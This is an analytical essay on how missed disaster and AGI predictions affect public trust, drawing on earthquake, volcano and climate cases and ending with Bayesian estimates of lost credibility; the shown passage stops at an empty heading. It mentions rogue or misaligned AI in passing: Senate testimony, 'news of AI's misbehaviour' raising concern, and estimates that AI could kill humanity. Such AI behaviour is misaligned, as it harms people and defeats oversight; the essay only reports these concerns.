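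| | Remembered one (202 people) | Did not (146 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a damaging earthquake within a year | 46.5% → 38.1% | 35.2% → 34.5% |
| Thought scientists could already predict earthquakes fairly accurately | 46.0% → 56.9% | 44.5% → 60.3% |
| Well prepared at home | 54.5% → 76.3% | 51.4% → 67.1% |

The figures run from February 1977 to the end of 1978. The first row looks like a cry-wolf effect, since expectation fell by eight points among people who remembered a failure and by less than one among the rest. But chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small. Confidence in scientists rose in both groups, though somewhat less among those who remembered a failure. Preparedness rose more among those who remembered one, which is the opposite of what a cry-wolf effect would produce.

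Turner and colleagues took this as evidence against a false alarm effect. They preferred a simpler explanation, that people worry about what they hear others talking about. Concern fell along with newspaper coverage of earthquake prediction, and it fell furthest among people who thought the coverage had declined. The researchers offered this explanation only as a hypothesis for others to test.

However, their evidence has a large gap. They began interviewing in January 1977, after Minturn's date had passed and Whitcomb had withdrawn his prediction, so anyone those two had disillusioned was already disillusioned in the first survey. The later rounds measure the slow fading of the Uplift, which had no deadline, so they provide little evidence about the weeks after a predicted date.

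Few of those who said they remembered a failed prediction could describe Whitcomb's or Minturn's recognisably. Nineteen months after Minturn's date, half of those interviewed said they would take seriously a prediction by a self-educated amateur. A small, unpredicted earthquake on New Year's Day 1979 weakened faith in the future of scientific prediction more than the quiet months had, although a stronger one in Santa Barbara the previous August had no such effect.

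*When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan* (Sakakibara and Ozono, 2026) partly fills this gap by surveying people before and after the date of a predicted disaster. A manga artist had dreamed of a great disaster, and a rumour spread across East Asia that it would strike Japan on 5 July 2025. The study surveyed 318 Japanese adults on 3 July and again on 10 July. About nine in ten had heard of the prophecy, but hardly any believed it. The average belief was 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7, and only five people were at 5 or above.

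Afterwards the same people remembered having believed the prediction less than they had said at the time (1.89), and having worried and stockpiled less. The shifts were small, but they mean that surveys started after a failed prediction will underestimate how much people believed it. People who no longer remember believing may feel less let down, which would weaken any cry-wolf effect. The stronger believers also allowed the disaster slightly more time to arrive than they had a week earlier.

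Sakakibara and Ozono didn't ask how people would respond to the next official warning, but they cite research on a hoax message in Ghana that predicted an earthquake. After learning that the message was false, many people there said they would still be willing to believe a future prediction, whoever made it.

### What it cost towns and officials

When a missed prediction did serious damage, much of it usually came before the predicted date. Sakakibara and Ozono mention reports that tourist arrivals from Hong Kong fell by more than 30% because of the prophecy. Lima suffered much worse damage ahead of a predicted date in 1981.

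Brian Brady, a physicist at the US Bureau of Mines, and William Spence of the USGS forecast a series of enormous earthquakes off the coast of Peru for the second half of 1981. Peruvian newspapers put the forecast on their front pages that January. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council reviewed it the same week and found nothing in the data or the theory to support it. Brady kept revising the dates, and the public settled on 28 June for the first earthquake. John Filson, a USGS official, flew to Lima to be there on the day. The earthquake did not come, and Brady withdrew the prediction in July. A rough estimate puts the loss at $100 million, mostly from tourists who stayed away.

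Visitors stayed away because they believed the forecast or thought the trip wasn't worth the risk, so none of that loss came from the cry-wolf effect. Nobody seems to have measured whether Peruvians trusted the next warning less. The expert panel rejected the forecast five months before the date, but this did not prevent the losses.

At Mammoth Lakes, a ski town in California's Long Valley, a warning did hurt the people who gave it. Strong earthquakes had shaken the area in 1980 and the ground was rising, and in May 1982 the USGS issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three alert levels. The Los Angeles Times reported it before the agency had told local officials. Residents blamed the agency for falling property values and called it the "US Guessing Society". Voters turned against county supervisors who had backed a second road out of town, and the county named the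 road the Mammoth Scenic Loop, a name that sounded better to visitors than "escape route". No eruption followed. The agency soon replaced its three levels with one, and the notice lapsed.

The economists Richard Bernknopf, David Brookshire and Mark Thayer later found that the official notices had affected investment and what owners thought their homes were worth, but not the number of visitors. The losses were therefore narrower than the angry town believed. The lack of a date in the notice probably made matters worse, because Mammoth Lakes had no day on which the danger was officially over, whereas the people of Lima could stop worrying after 28 June.

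The costliest of these false alarms was on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. The volcano La Soufrière began throwing out steam and ash in July 1976, and in August the authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people. Claude Allègre, who directed the geophysics institute in Paris, supported the evacuation and quarrelled in public with Haroun Tazieff, a prominent volcanologist at the institute, who insisted that no major eruption was coming. In November an international panel found the danger low, and people began to go home after months away. Some families and businesses never returned to the town of Basse-Terre. There was no major eruption and the volcano killed nobody, but Tazieff lost his post despite having been right.

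Some calculations that favour frequent alarms leave out costs of this kind. Ardid and colleagues estimated that 40 false alarms would have been worth it at Ontake, but they counted only short-term disruption, not longer-term effects on the economy. That omission is reasonable for closing a hiking trail, but the same calculation would be a poor guide to evacuating a town for months.

In the fable the villagers stop listening, but officials who remember failed predictions may also become slow to give the alarm. In 1985 mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz killed more than 20,000 people in Colombia, most of them in the town of Armero. The volcanologist Barry Voight, who studied the disaster, concluded that the authorities had delayed because they were unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

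### What the missed dates did to earthquake prediction

Earthquake scientists also made dated predictions about their own progress. In 1975, the headline of a popular article by the geophysicist Frank Press, who later chaired the international panel on Guadeloupe, said reliable forecasts were possible within a decade. The next year, a US National Academy of Sciences panel wrote more cautiously that routine, reliable predictions might be possible within ten years in areas with enough instruments. Prediction was a major goal of the federal earthquake programme when it began in 1977, according to LibreTexts' *Earthquake Forecasting by Scientists*.

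Much of the optimism was due to events in China. In February 1975 officials evacuated people around Haicheng hours before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake. Some residents stayed indoors because they had already been through several false alarms, according to Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors*, but the warning seems to have saved thousands of lives. Seventeen months later the Tangshan earthquake struck without an official warning and killed hundreds of thousands. Seismologists later doubted that the success at Haicheng came from a method others could use.

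The American test was Parkfield, a tiny settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps between them were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, an average of about 22, so the next was due around 1988. William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the USGS treated the 1934 earthquake as one that had come early. Without it the series looks almost regular, and they gave a 95% chance that the next earthquake would come before 1993. The USGS adopted this as an official forecast in 1985, after outside experts had reviewed it. Officials mailed households at risk a brochure explaining what to do.

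The Parkfield earthquakes looked regular partly because the forecasters left out the case that did not fit. If all five gaps between earthquakes are counted, their standard deviation is about seven years, and a 95% window centred on 1988 extends into the early 2000s. James Savage, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, which had issued the forecast, criticised it in a 1993 paper, *The Parkfield Prediction Fallacy*. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, 38 years after the previous one.

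Parkfield also had a short-term false alarm in October 1992, when a moderate earthquake nearby prompted the USGS to announce a 37% chance that the expected earthquake would come within three days. It did not come. None of this seems to have turned the locals against seismology, and Parkfield advertises itself to visitors as the earthquake capital of the world.

The programme continued after its deadline. A review panel recommended keeping the instruments in place because the overdue earthquake was still likely, and as a result the 2004 earthquake is among the best recorded in history. Discouragingly, the instruments picked up no clear sign of it in the days before.

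The science of earthquake prediction fared worse. Funding and prestige moved towards estimating long-run hazard and making buildings safer, and in 1997 Robert Geller and colleagues published *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* in *Science*. Agencies now publish probabilities over decades, such as the USGS estimate of a 72% chance of a magnitude 6.7 or larger earthquake in the San Francisco Bay area between 2014 and 2043. A single quiet year doesn't show that such a forecast was wrong, but the forecast gives nobody a reason to leave home on a particular day.

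Seismologists changed their minds because the method's predictions failed, at Parkfield and elsewhere. They knew that record far better than the public did, so their change of mind was not a cry-wolf effect. A field in this position risks overcorrecting, so that serious work on a discredited question becomes hard to fund or to admit to.

### Climate deadlines that have passed

Climate change has produced many more dated predictions. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a release from their university, Carnegie Mellon, 48 of the 79 predictions had expired by the end of 2020, and none of the catastrophes they predicted had happened. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty about the date.

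The 11 predictions from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years ahead on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years ahead. Rode and Fischbeck conclude that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away. Individual predictions varied widely, though. Even if all 11 early predictions had expired by 2020, at least 37 of the 68 later ones had too, so more than half of the later ones gave a date less than 21 years ahead.

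Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failures make people unwilling to take later forecasts seriously, and lead them to distrust sound science as well. For example, a scientist may correctly predict how much the sea will rise. A campaigner may then use that figure to predict that a city will flood by a certain year, and be wrong because people build defences or move. When the city stays dry, the public may doubt the sea-level figure too.

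Failed predictions could plausibly reduce trust, but Rode and Fischbeck measured only how many predictions failed and how many search results each prediction had, not whether anyone's trust fell. Some of their cases are also hard to score. They cite Prince Charles's repeated warnings of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless the world acted by a certain date. That date can be read as a deadline for action, after which collapse becomes unavoidable, so it can pass without a collapse even if the warning is right. Listeners may well count the warning as a failure anyway, which is a good reason for forecasters to say whether a date is when they expect the disaster or the deadline for preventing it.

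Their best evidence is that scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, non-scientists did so in less than half of theirs, and the forecasts that mentioned it had fewer search results. The public therefore mostly sees the confident forecasts, which fail most visibly. Fame could explain part of this, since a famous non-scientist gets more coverage than a climatologist whether or not either mentions uncertainty.

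Browning's case shows that hedging a prediction can do little good once its date is widely known. His New Madrid forecast gave even odds of an earthquake, but television crews still came to cover one.

Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to make smaller, shorter-term predictions, regularly and with stated uncertainty, so that people can learn how accurate a forecaster is before they have to judge the big claims. The residents of New Madrid had no such series of outcomes to learn from. This approach works only if skill at small predictions carries over to large ones, and Rode and Fischbeck themselves say that large predictions usually fail at a different step, between the physical event and its consequences for people.

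## What has happened when predicted dates for AGI have passed?

Forecasters have been predicting dates for human-level AI for more than sixty years, and several of those dates have passed. A date that has passed is different from one that a forecaster revised before it arrived, but newspapers often call any revised date a failure. Much of the public argument about failed AGI predictions is about revised dates.

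### Dates that expired

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. He gave no probability. In 1985 computers could do only a small part of that work, so the prediction failed.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 statements by 30 people between 1950 and 2025, with deadlines that had passed by 28 August 2026. Simon and Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, have two entries each, and Elon Musk has six. All but two of the 44 predicted that something would come sooner than it did. The list is a weak guide to how often AI forecasters are wrong, because it leaves out predictions that came true. It also includes predictions about robotaxis and job losses, and some entries are hard to score. For example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, stated a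 range of probabilities, and the list scores only the early end.

Elon Musk's predictions are the clearest recent cases because they name AGI or something close to it. In 2020, he said that AI would be "vastly smarter" than humans within five years. The table lists his later statements, as reported by FOX 35 Orlando (*Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*), BusinessLIVE (2024), Fortune (2024) and Marcus (2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*).

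| When | What AI would do | Stated confidence | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Be smarter than any single human | "Probably" | End of 2025 | Expired |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than the smartest human | "Probably" | "Next year, within two years" | Expired in April 2026 at the latest |
| October 2024 | Do anything a human can do | No probability reported | Within a year or two | Expired in October 2026 at the latest |
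| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | No probability | End of 2027 | Still open |

Reporters gave different deadlines for the prediction Elon Musk made in his April 2024 interview. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, took it to mean the end of 2025. BusinessLIVE wrote "by next year, or by 2026", which could be read generously as the end of this month.

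Musk's prediction failed by his own definition of AGI, an AI smarter than the smartest human. Even forecasters who expect AGI very soon still place an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything in the future. Musk's defenders could claim a partial success, because "smarter" has no agreed test and the best models already outdo nearly everyone at mathematics.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, wrote that Musk had simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. That is mostly fair, but Musk also changed the claim. His October 2024 prediction covered anything a human can do, while his August 2026 prediction excludes physical work and requires superhuman performance at the rest. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against the prediction both times, and says Musk never replied.

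Musk has kept moving his predicted date later. In March 2024 it was 21 months away, and in August 2026 his new date was 16 months away. The next month, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reported that Musk expected AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

### How far AI advanced meanwhile

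AI advanced very quickly while these dates were passing. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that when researchers asked Anthropic's Claude models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, they made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. It also reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and that an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

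Some predictions came true late. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Keenable counts both predictions as misses, citing later estimates of 25% to 30% at major companies. But in September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI was writing almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). By his account, the second prediction came true at those companies at most about six months late.

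Keenable counts a predicted deadline as wrong even if the event happens later, just as a tornado warning is wrong if the tornado comes after it expires. This is a sensible way to grade forecasters. But anyone who concluded from the missed deadline that AI would not take over programming was soon wrong on a question that mattered more than the date.

Forecasters also overestimated AI's progress in 2025, the year of Musk's first deadline. Epoch AI, a research institute, argued in a review that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of it. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 had tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, so their short-term forecasts offer some of the regular checks that Rode and Fischbeck wanted from climate scientists. These checks are imperfect, since some people expect AGI late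 because they think benchmark scores are a poor guide to it.

### What "AI 2027" predicted

The best-known dated prediction has not yet reached its date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, how AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, already had a reputation for accuracy because of a 2021 post predicting the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised that post. Two of the errors it noted were that the US restricted chip exports to China, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, years earlier than the post predicted.

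AI 2027 treated 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, which is different from the median, the year by which AGI has an even chance of existing. The same Astral Codex Ten post carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Suppose a forecast gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 35%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2028.

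Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about this to the scenario's page in November 2025, seven months after publication. But the title still includes 2027, and most people who have heard of the scenario have presumably not read the note.

### How the authors moved their dates

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median AGI forecasts of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his co-author on the scenario. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported in April 2026.

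| When stated | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2070 in 2018, but by January 2025 it had moved earlier, to 2027. Over the next year it moved about three and a half years later. The main reason he gave in November 2025 was that events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario. A forecast that slips by more than a year per year looks bad, and critics could reasonably ask whether it would keep slipping.

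Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2026 update relied mostly on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI can complete, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They had thought this length was doubling about every five and a half months, and now think it doubles every four to four and a half. Both also chose earlier dates for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

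The forecasts changed little in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on its arrival by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Any headline that gives one year for "the *AI 2027* team" leaves out both the differences between the forecasters and the width of their ranges.

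The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They have largely returned to the year in the title of *AI 2027*, about eighteen months after moving away from it.

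The main cause was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given that less than a 4% chance. By this measure, their August forecast had greatly underestimated how much AI was speeding up progress. Headlines about failed AI predictions rarely cover errors in this direction.

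There are reasons for caution about the November dates. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, and METR said it would not be surprised by a speed-up in Anthropic's progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Several of the Lifland group's methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but most of them extrapolate the same recent burst of progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If that progress slows, the dates will move later again.

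*AI 2027* also made many smaller predictions, which its authors have scored. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August to 70–90%. At 65%, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They may have graded their own work leniently, but they published the results that counted against them, and most AGI forecasters have never scored themselves.

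### What falls due in 2027

Several predicted dates fall in the next thirteen months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027. It is unclear how probable Anthropic considered the prediction, because some of its statements, such as those that begin "we expect", suggest more than 50%, and others are vaguer. Redwood instead expected AI to make research engineers inside the companies about twice as productive by early 2027. By August 2026, Kokotajlo already estimated that AI had made programming about twice as fast, and Anthropic's own staff had estimated a fourfold speed-up in an April survey.

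Redwood also pointed out that the public may not be able to tell on the predicted date whether Anthropic was right, because a company might keep its most powerful model private. After a tornado warning, people can check whether a tornado came. When a predicted date for AGI passes, some people may decide the prediction failed while others believe the system exists but hasn't been released.

How much a miss should hurt the *AI 2027* team depends on which of its forecasts a listener heard. Take someone who gives even odds to two views: the forecaster is right, or AGI before 2028 is impossible. If 2027 ends without AGI, and the forecaster had given it a 35% chance, as in the made-up forecast above, belief in the forecaster falls to

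(0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5) = 39%.

If the forecaster had said 65%, the top of the November range, the figure would fall to 26%. Moving the dates forward in November meant that a miss would count more against the forecasters.

Lifland and colleagues also made explicit in August that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow down next year, as the group urges, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Many people who remember only the year will still count it as a miss.

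### How newspapers and officials reacted

In the winter of 2025–26, before 2027 had begun, newspapers treated a revision of a 2027 forecast as a failed prediction. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc said that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was now changing the date. The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident of 2027. It also objected that some articles had exaggerated the delay by comparing its old most likely year with a new median, and had presented Lifland's estimates as Kokotajlo's.

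The project accepted part of the blame. It had not displayed its old medians prominently, and its website had shown Lifland's estimates by default until after the articles came out.

Musk has been treated more gently, at least in headlines. In August and September 2026, *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (Free Press Journal, 2026) and Jin's article both led with his new date, and neither headline mentioned that he had previously named 2025. Two headlines are a tiny sample, but they fit Marcus's complaint that most of the media don't know how to handle such predictions. Musk's August post had more than 1.5 million views when Marcus copied it, so he still had a large audience after the missed dates.

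Some officials have cited the slow arrival of AGI to dismiss warnings about AI. In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because they had assumed a rapid take-off in which one company's model would leave the others far behind. None of the dates for AGI in *AI 2027* had passed when he wrote that. Sacks was also already sceptical of AI regulation, so he may only have found slower progress a convenient argument.

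Others in Washington kept listening. A Senate subcommittee invited Kokotajlo to testify in September 2026, though newspapers had reported the previous winter that he had changed his dates. He gave the senators another dated estimate, about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, testified at the same hearing and thanked the senators for taking rogue AI seriously. But senators who hold a hearing on rogue AI are already worried about it, so their invitation is little evidence that their colleagues are still paying attention.

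The clearest official reaction to unmet promises came in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British research council and found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Britain then cut support for AI at most of its universities. Simon's twenty-year prediction still had twelve years to run, so Lighthill was judging results, not an expired date. Seismologists reacted in much the same way after Parkfield, and in both cases people had good reason to be disappointed.

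### Why high public concern settles little

In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of US adults held that view. The figure might have been lower if missed AGI dates had made the public complacent about AI.

Concern about AI might have been higher still without the missed dates. A single poll can't show what people would have said if Musk had never named 2025, and AI changed a great deal over the same period. If missed dates lowered concern by five points while new products, job fears and news of AI's misbehaviour raised it by twenty, concern would still rise by fifteen points, and the poll wouldn't reveal the harm from the missed dates.

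Earlier polls also cannot show the effect of Musk's end-of-2025 date expiring, because they were taken before it did, but they can serve as a baseline. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the growing use of AI in daily life, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Most of the rise came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

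The question about speed also measures something other than trust in people who warn about AGI. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because it threatens their job and still dismiss the next person who predicts a year for AGI, while someone who believes every forecast may welcome AGI and want it sooner. Many respondents have probably never heard of a failed AGI prediction. Few people in Los Angeles could describe the failed earthquake predictions of 1976, even though those concerned the area where they lived.

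## How far do the warning findings apply to missed AGI dates?

Polls can't show whether forecasters have lost their audience because of missed AGI dates, so people who argue about it usually rely on the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Some fear that nobody will be listening by the time a warning is right. Others think the comparison is unfair, or that early warnings are worth some lost credibility.

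### The case for worrying

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus warned of "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". "Doomers" are people who think AI may well destroy humanity. Marcus isn't one, but he thinks even ten to twenty years is a short time to prepare.

Marcus spends most of the essay on a different complaint. He argues that people who predicted AGI within two or three years gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the companies' products were vital to the nation's survival. He thinks this may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military, turned on Anthropic when it refused to let him use its AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. OpenAI signed a contract instead. Marcus added in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026) that investors put in billions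 more every time somebody says AI will kill everyone.

The officials Marcus describes put too much faith in AI's power, unlike the villagers in the fable, who stop believing the warnings. Both reactions could happen, because an official can accept that AI is powerful and still dismiss the claim that it is dangerous. But there is little evidence that the warnings caused the government's interest in AI, which could also come from AI companies' advertising or the military's obvious reasons to want a useful tool.

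Some of the worry comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and funds much of the work on AI risk. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from late 2025, warned that a crash in AI investment would damage the credibility of people who said AGI was near. It compared their habit of postponing dates with that of Elon Musk, who had predicted for roughly seven years that self-driving Teslas were about a year away. The median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. Less than a year later, though, the *AI 2027* team had moved its dates earlier again.

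*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed in mid-2025 that people worried about AI should stop and seriously reconsider if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same. One reply objected that most people who expected AGI soon thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so an uneventful 2028 would give them little reason to reconsider. The condition also looks unlikely to be met, since AI has already taken over most programming at the leading companies and proved famous theorems. Still, it is a good idea for forecasters to agree in advance on what would change their minds, and few have done so.

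### The case for warning anyway

*how much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that people now accuse others of crying wolf too freely. The boy in the fable lied, but people apply the phrase to anyone whose warning doesn't come true. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth raising up to ninety-nine false alarms to stop one attack, which is the cost-loss rule again. The essay mainly warns that people who see a real danger may keep quiet until the evidence is undeniable, because they expect to get only one chance.

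The essay also admits a problem with this defence. Someone who warns of a 1% danger will usually see nothing happen, so "I never said it was likely" could excuse any number of bad warnings. The essay's solution is to collect and score each person's predictions. That works for people who make many predictions, but most people who warn about AGI have made very few that anyone can score.

Others accept that credibility will suffer and think the work is worth it. A reply to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argued that a 10% chance of AGI arriving soon would justify the movement's work. The post had cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought existing approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, and the reply pointed out that a 10% chance is consistent with "unlikely". Critics of this argument answered that the money might have gone to preventing nuclear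 war, and that a pause in AI development could delay useful medical research.

A reply to *broad timelines*, another forum post, also argues for concentrating on early AGI, because planning is easier for a world that has changed little and an early arrival is probably riskier. These are good reasons, but preparing for early AGI doesn't require announcing a year.

Announcing a year may not win much support. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave 2,440 US adults forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but didn't noticeably change support for retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income. The experiment concerned jobs, not catastrophe, and a short text may affect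 people less than a year of news coverage. But if the result holds more widely, forecasters who name a near date risk their credibility and gain little public support.

### What one missed forecast should cost

How much credibility a forecaster should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a listener gives even odds to two views. On one, the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they call 50% likely happen half the time. On the other, the forecaster is an alarmist whose predicted events arrive 5% of the time, whatever probability they state. The forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by a certain date, and the date passes without it. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief that the forecaster is calibrated becomes

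(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.25 / 0.725 = 34%.

The table repeats the calculation for other forecasts, and for a listener who sees the event happen.

| Stated probability | Trust if the event doesn't come | Trust if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance should lose almost no credibility if it doesn't happen, because nine in ten such events won't happen if the forecaster is well calibrated. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. If that hasn't happened by September 2036, that alone will be a poor reason to think less of Hubinger.

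Repeated misses add up. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance in each of ten successive years and it never arrives, our confidence in that forecaster should fall from 50% to 37%. That is a slightly smaller drop than after one missed forecast of 50%.

The 5% is invented, but the results depend little on it. If the alarmist's predictions never came true, the three figures after a miss would be 47%, 33% and 9%. The listener's starting belief matters much more. A listener who was 90% sure of the forecaster would still be 83% sure after a missed 50% forecast.

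### When people hear only the date

All of this assumes the listener remembers the probability. Many people will remember only "AGI by 2027" and take it as almost a promise. If the forecaster said 10% and they hear 90%, their trust after a miss falls to 10% when it should have stayed at 49%. If the forecaster said 50% and four in five listeners hear 90%, average trust after a miss is about 15% when it should be 34%.

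The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, lists both a hedged and an unhedged prediction as falsified. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1970 Marvin Minsky wrote, without hedging, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist within three to eight years. Neither machine was built in time, but Good's miss should reduce trust much less than Minsky's because Good allowed for the chance that he was wrong.

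Hedging protects a forecaster only if the audience sees the hedge. In the experiments by Jenkins, Harris and colleagues, stating probabilities as numbers preserved experts' credibility, but every participant read the numbers.

### No hit to restore trust

A tornado office that gives seven false alarms in ten warnings still gets three right. No prediction of AGI's arrival has yet come true, and by the arithmetic above, a single hit can outweigh several misses. Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail. If the catastrophe Hubinger gives a 10% chance happens, nobody will be left to trust the forecast more. AGI is different, because people might well be around to see it arrive.

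This difference should make missed AGI dates more damaging than false tornado warnings, though the evidence for that is mostly arithmetic. The closest real case is New York, where most residents had only Irene to go by when Sandy approached, but surveys there did not settle whether that experience affected evacuation.

Some AI predictions on narrower questions have come true, though often late. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

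Predictions about smaller, nearer milestones could supply the successes that missed AGI dates do not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 survey on when AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. When the survey opened in April, the best figure was 1.5 hours. If that figure doubles every four to four and a half months, the rate Kokotajlo and Lifland used for METR's measurements, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. People who expected fast progress would then have been clearly right on a question where the median public answer was ten years too late.

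Such a success is less certain to win back trust. LeClerc's students started with poor forecasts and didn't regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

### One long wait

Tornado warnings and laboratory alarms come often and end quickly, while a dated AGI prediction involves years of waiting for one deadline. A single prediction doesn't make people take shelter again and again, so it shouldn't cause the fatigue that Van Dijcke and colleagues found in Ukraine. People also forget missed predictions, as Los Angeles residents did after 1976. Both points suggest that one missed date should do less harm than a series of false alarms.

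The advantage disappears if the predictions never stop. Read argued in *the ai backlash backlash* that insiders have whispered for years that AGI is close, and that even the smartest of them no longer have much credibility on timelines. Read's argument doesn't depend on any single date having been missed.

The closest evidence is Atwood and Major's panel in the Midwest, where almost half said they would pay less attention to the next earthquake prediction. Much like the AGI case, Browning's forecast was a single famous prediction with a long build-up and a public deadline. But nearly all the experts had rejected his theory, whereas some AGI forecasters build AI themselves.

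### A miss that nobody can score

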